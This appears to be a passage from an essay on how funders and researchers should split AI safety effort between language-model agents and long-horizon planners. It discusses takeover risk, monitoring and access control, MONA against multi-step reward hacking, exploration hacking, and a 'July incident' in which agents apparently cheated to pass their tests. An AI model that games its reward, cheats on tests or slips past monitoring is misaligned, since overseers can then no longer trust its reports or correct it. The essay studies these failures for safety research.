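Seth Herd complained in March 2025 that most alignment researchers he had met at a recent conference were not explicitly focused on agents built from language models. In *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, Herd (2025) put the chance that such agents would be the first AI able to take control at around 60%. He suggested that researchers might neglect these agents because they think aligning a language model mostly aligns the agent built on it, or because they expect some other kind of AI to be able to take control first.

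Caleb Biddulph, who had been at the same conference, thought most people did expect language-model agents to be the main route. He found it hard to picture an alternative, since even an agent that had learned mainly from video would need language to understand instructions. AlphaProof also started from a language model, and Biddulph thought it unlikely to seek power because its goals all lie inside a formal problem. Herd answered that if people expect these agents, it is more puzzling that they don't study the new problems that arise when a language model becomes part of a more autonomous system.

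Campbell Hutcheson replied that researchers tend to study either what earlier theorists predicted or what already exists. Language-model agents were neither, so he expected work on them to grow within about a year, once there were good examples to study. Herd agreed but worried that waiting a year would use up a fifth to a third of the remaining time if dangerous systems were only three to five years away. He partly withdrew this point because researchers who waited would still be aligning language models, which also helps with agents.

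Hutcheson's forecast has been fairly accurate. Researchers now have many agents to study, and the July incident produced more than a thousand transcripts. But the incident happened 16 months after Herd's post, so much of this evidence came from a failure that earlier work on agents might have prevented.

The best reply to Herd is that mainstream laboratories already do this work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two defences. The first is to train a model well, using methods such as amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge what a model has done. The second is to use monitoring and access control to limit the harm from a misaligned model. Both apply to hybrid systems. The review also lists Farquhar and Varma, who co-wrote MONA, among DeepMind's safety researchers, so a large laboratory has worked on at least one method that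 directly targets multi-step reward hacking.

If this covers most of the need, outside funders should add little. But a laboratory can have suitable methods without using them on every training run and evaluation, as the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in July show. Laboratories also have the strongest reasons to fix failures that annoy customers or spoil their own measurements. Subtle hacks may do neither, so an independent researcher would have more reason to look for them. A fair test would be to train some copies of an agent with a company's usual methods and others with MONA, then compare how often they cheat on long tasks. If the usual methods did as well as MONA, the overlap would be large.

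### Hybrids as stand-ins for planners

Studying today's agents may teach researchers little about true planners. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, makes an argument of this kind, which the interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises. Companies run reinforcement learning over at most about a week, not years, so the natural prediction is that models learn to pursue short-term reward. Shah doesn't expect this to produce the ambitious long-term goals that would lead an AI to seek power. He also thinks most known examples of models lying and scheming don't resemble a competent AI pursuing such a goal.

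The July agents are consistent with this. They worked for days, and most of what they did related to passing their test. They provide good evidence about systems that pursue a high score until a task ends, but hardly any about systems that would pursue one goal for decades.

This objection weakens the case for using hybrids as a model of future planners, but not the case for studying them for their own sake. In the illustrative model, 20 points of the 44% come from the chance of a full shift and 24 come from present failures. If research on hybrids doesn't transfer to true planners at all, the funder should spend 24% on hybrids and 20% on a separate hedge. If this research meets half of the need after a shift, the split becomes 34% and 10%. A separate hedge is unnecessary only if the research transfers completely.

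Some people would put more into the separate hedge because they think language-model agents will stay manageable. *These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control* predicts that these agents will level off at about the intelligence of a smart human. Its author now sees agents that are not based on language models, or that improve vastly on them, as a large source of the remaining risk. A funder who shares this view would value work such as Byrnes's on reward functions even if it never helped a current product. So few people work on brain-like AGI safety that a few more would enlarge the field substantially.

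### Speeding up what one hopes to make safe

Research on planners could also speed up their development. A better way to train a world model may help people inspect an agent's predictions, but it also helps the agent plan. A method that keeps an agent's goals stable over long tasks could make the agent more reliable for its users, but also more dangerous if those goals are wrong.

Some projects risk advancing AI capabilities more than others. Developers can learn what to look for from tests for exploration hacking without learning how to build a better planner. MONA may make an agent less capable. But getting companies to switch to a safer kind of agent requires making that agent competitive, which is hard to do without advancing AI capabilities.

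The risk that safety research speeds up AI development also depends on how many other people already work on the same thing. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve outcome-trained agents and, in the case of AMI Labs, world models, so a small safety team is unlikely to speed up either by much. The risk is greater for a kind of AI that hardly anyone knows how to build, because one published idea could save others years of work. This objection has therefore become weaker for hybrid systems as they have come into use, but it still applies to the unfamiliar planners that a separate hedge would address. Researchers studying those planners could work on rewards and tests first, and think carefully before publishing improved learning algorithms.

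### Decisions for a funder and a researcher

Whether a hedge should be a research priority now depends on how much present risk comes from planning, how much of that risk ordinary research covers, and how well lessons from hybrid systems apply to other systems.

| Belief | A funder would | A researcher would |
|---|---|---|
| Planning-type failures are a small part of present risk | Size the hedge by the chance of a full shift, and favour work that takes years | Choose ordinary language-model work, unless especially suited to theory |
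| They are a large part, and ordinary research covers them | Pay for independent checks on company methods | Join a company's training team, or test its methods on long tasks |
| They are a large part, and ordinary research misses many of them | Move money to reward design, multi-step hacks and exploration hacking | Extend MONA to long agent tasks, or study which hacks survive patching |
| Hybrids teach little about true planners | Pay for a separate hedge as well | Study planners with explicit world models, or reward functions for brain-like AI |

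A funder who can't decide between these beliefs could pay for a study to test them. Suppose the best share is equally likely to be 22% or 44%, depending on how much ordinary research covers. The best choice without further information is 33%, and a study that settled the question would be worth up to 2.7% of the whole budget. For a field that spends $100 million, that is $2.7 million, several times what Wijk and colleagues spent in free credits to investigate the July incident. The comparison of MONA with a company's usual methods would be a good study to fund, but it would need access to realistic training tasks. A funder could make that access a condition of a grant to a company, or pay an outside group to build similar tasks.

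A researcher has only one career, so where one more person would help most matters more than how the field should divide its effort. Someone who can run reinforcement learning on language models could start with learned approval for MONA, because the best version so far avoided cheating but rarely did the intended task. A theorist without access to large models could work on the off-switch problem, which few people study and which needs little computing. However, if the theorist's interest comes mainly from the July incident, the project should include a test on an outcome-trained agent.
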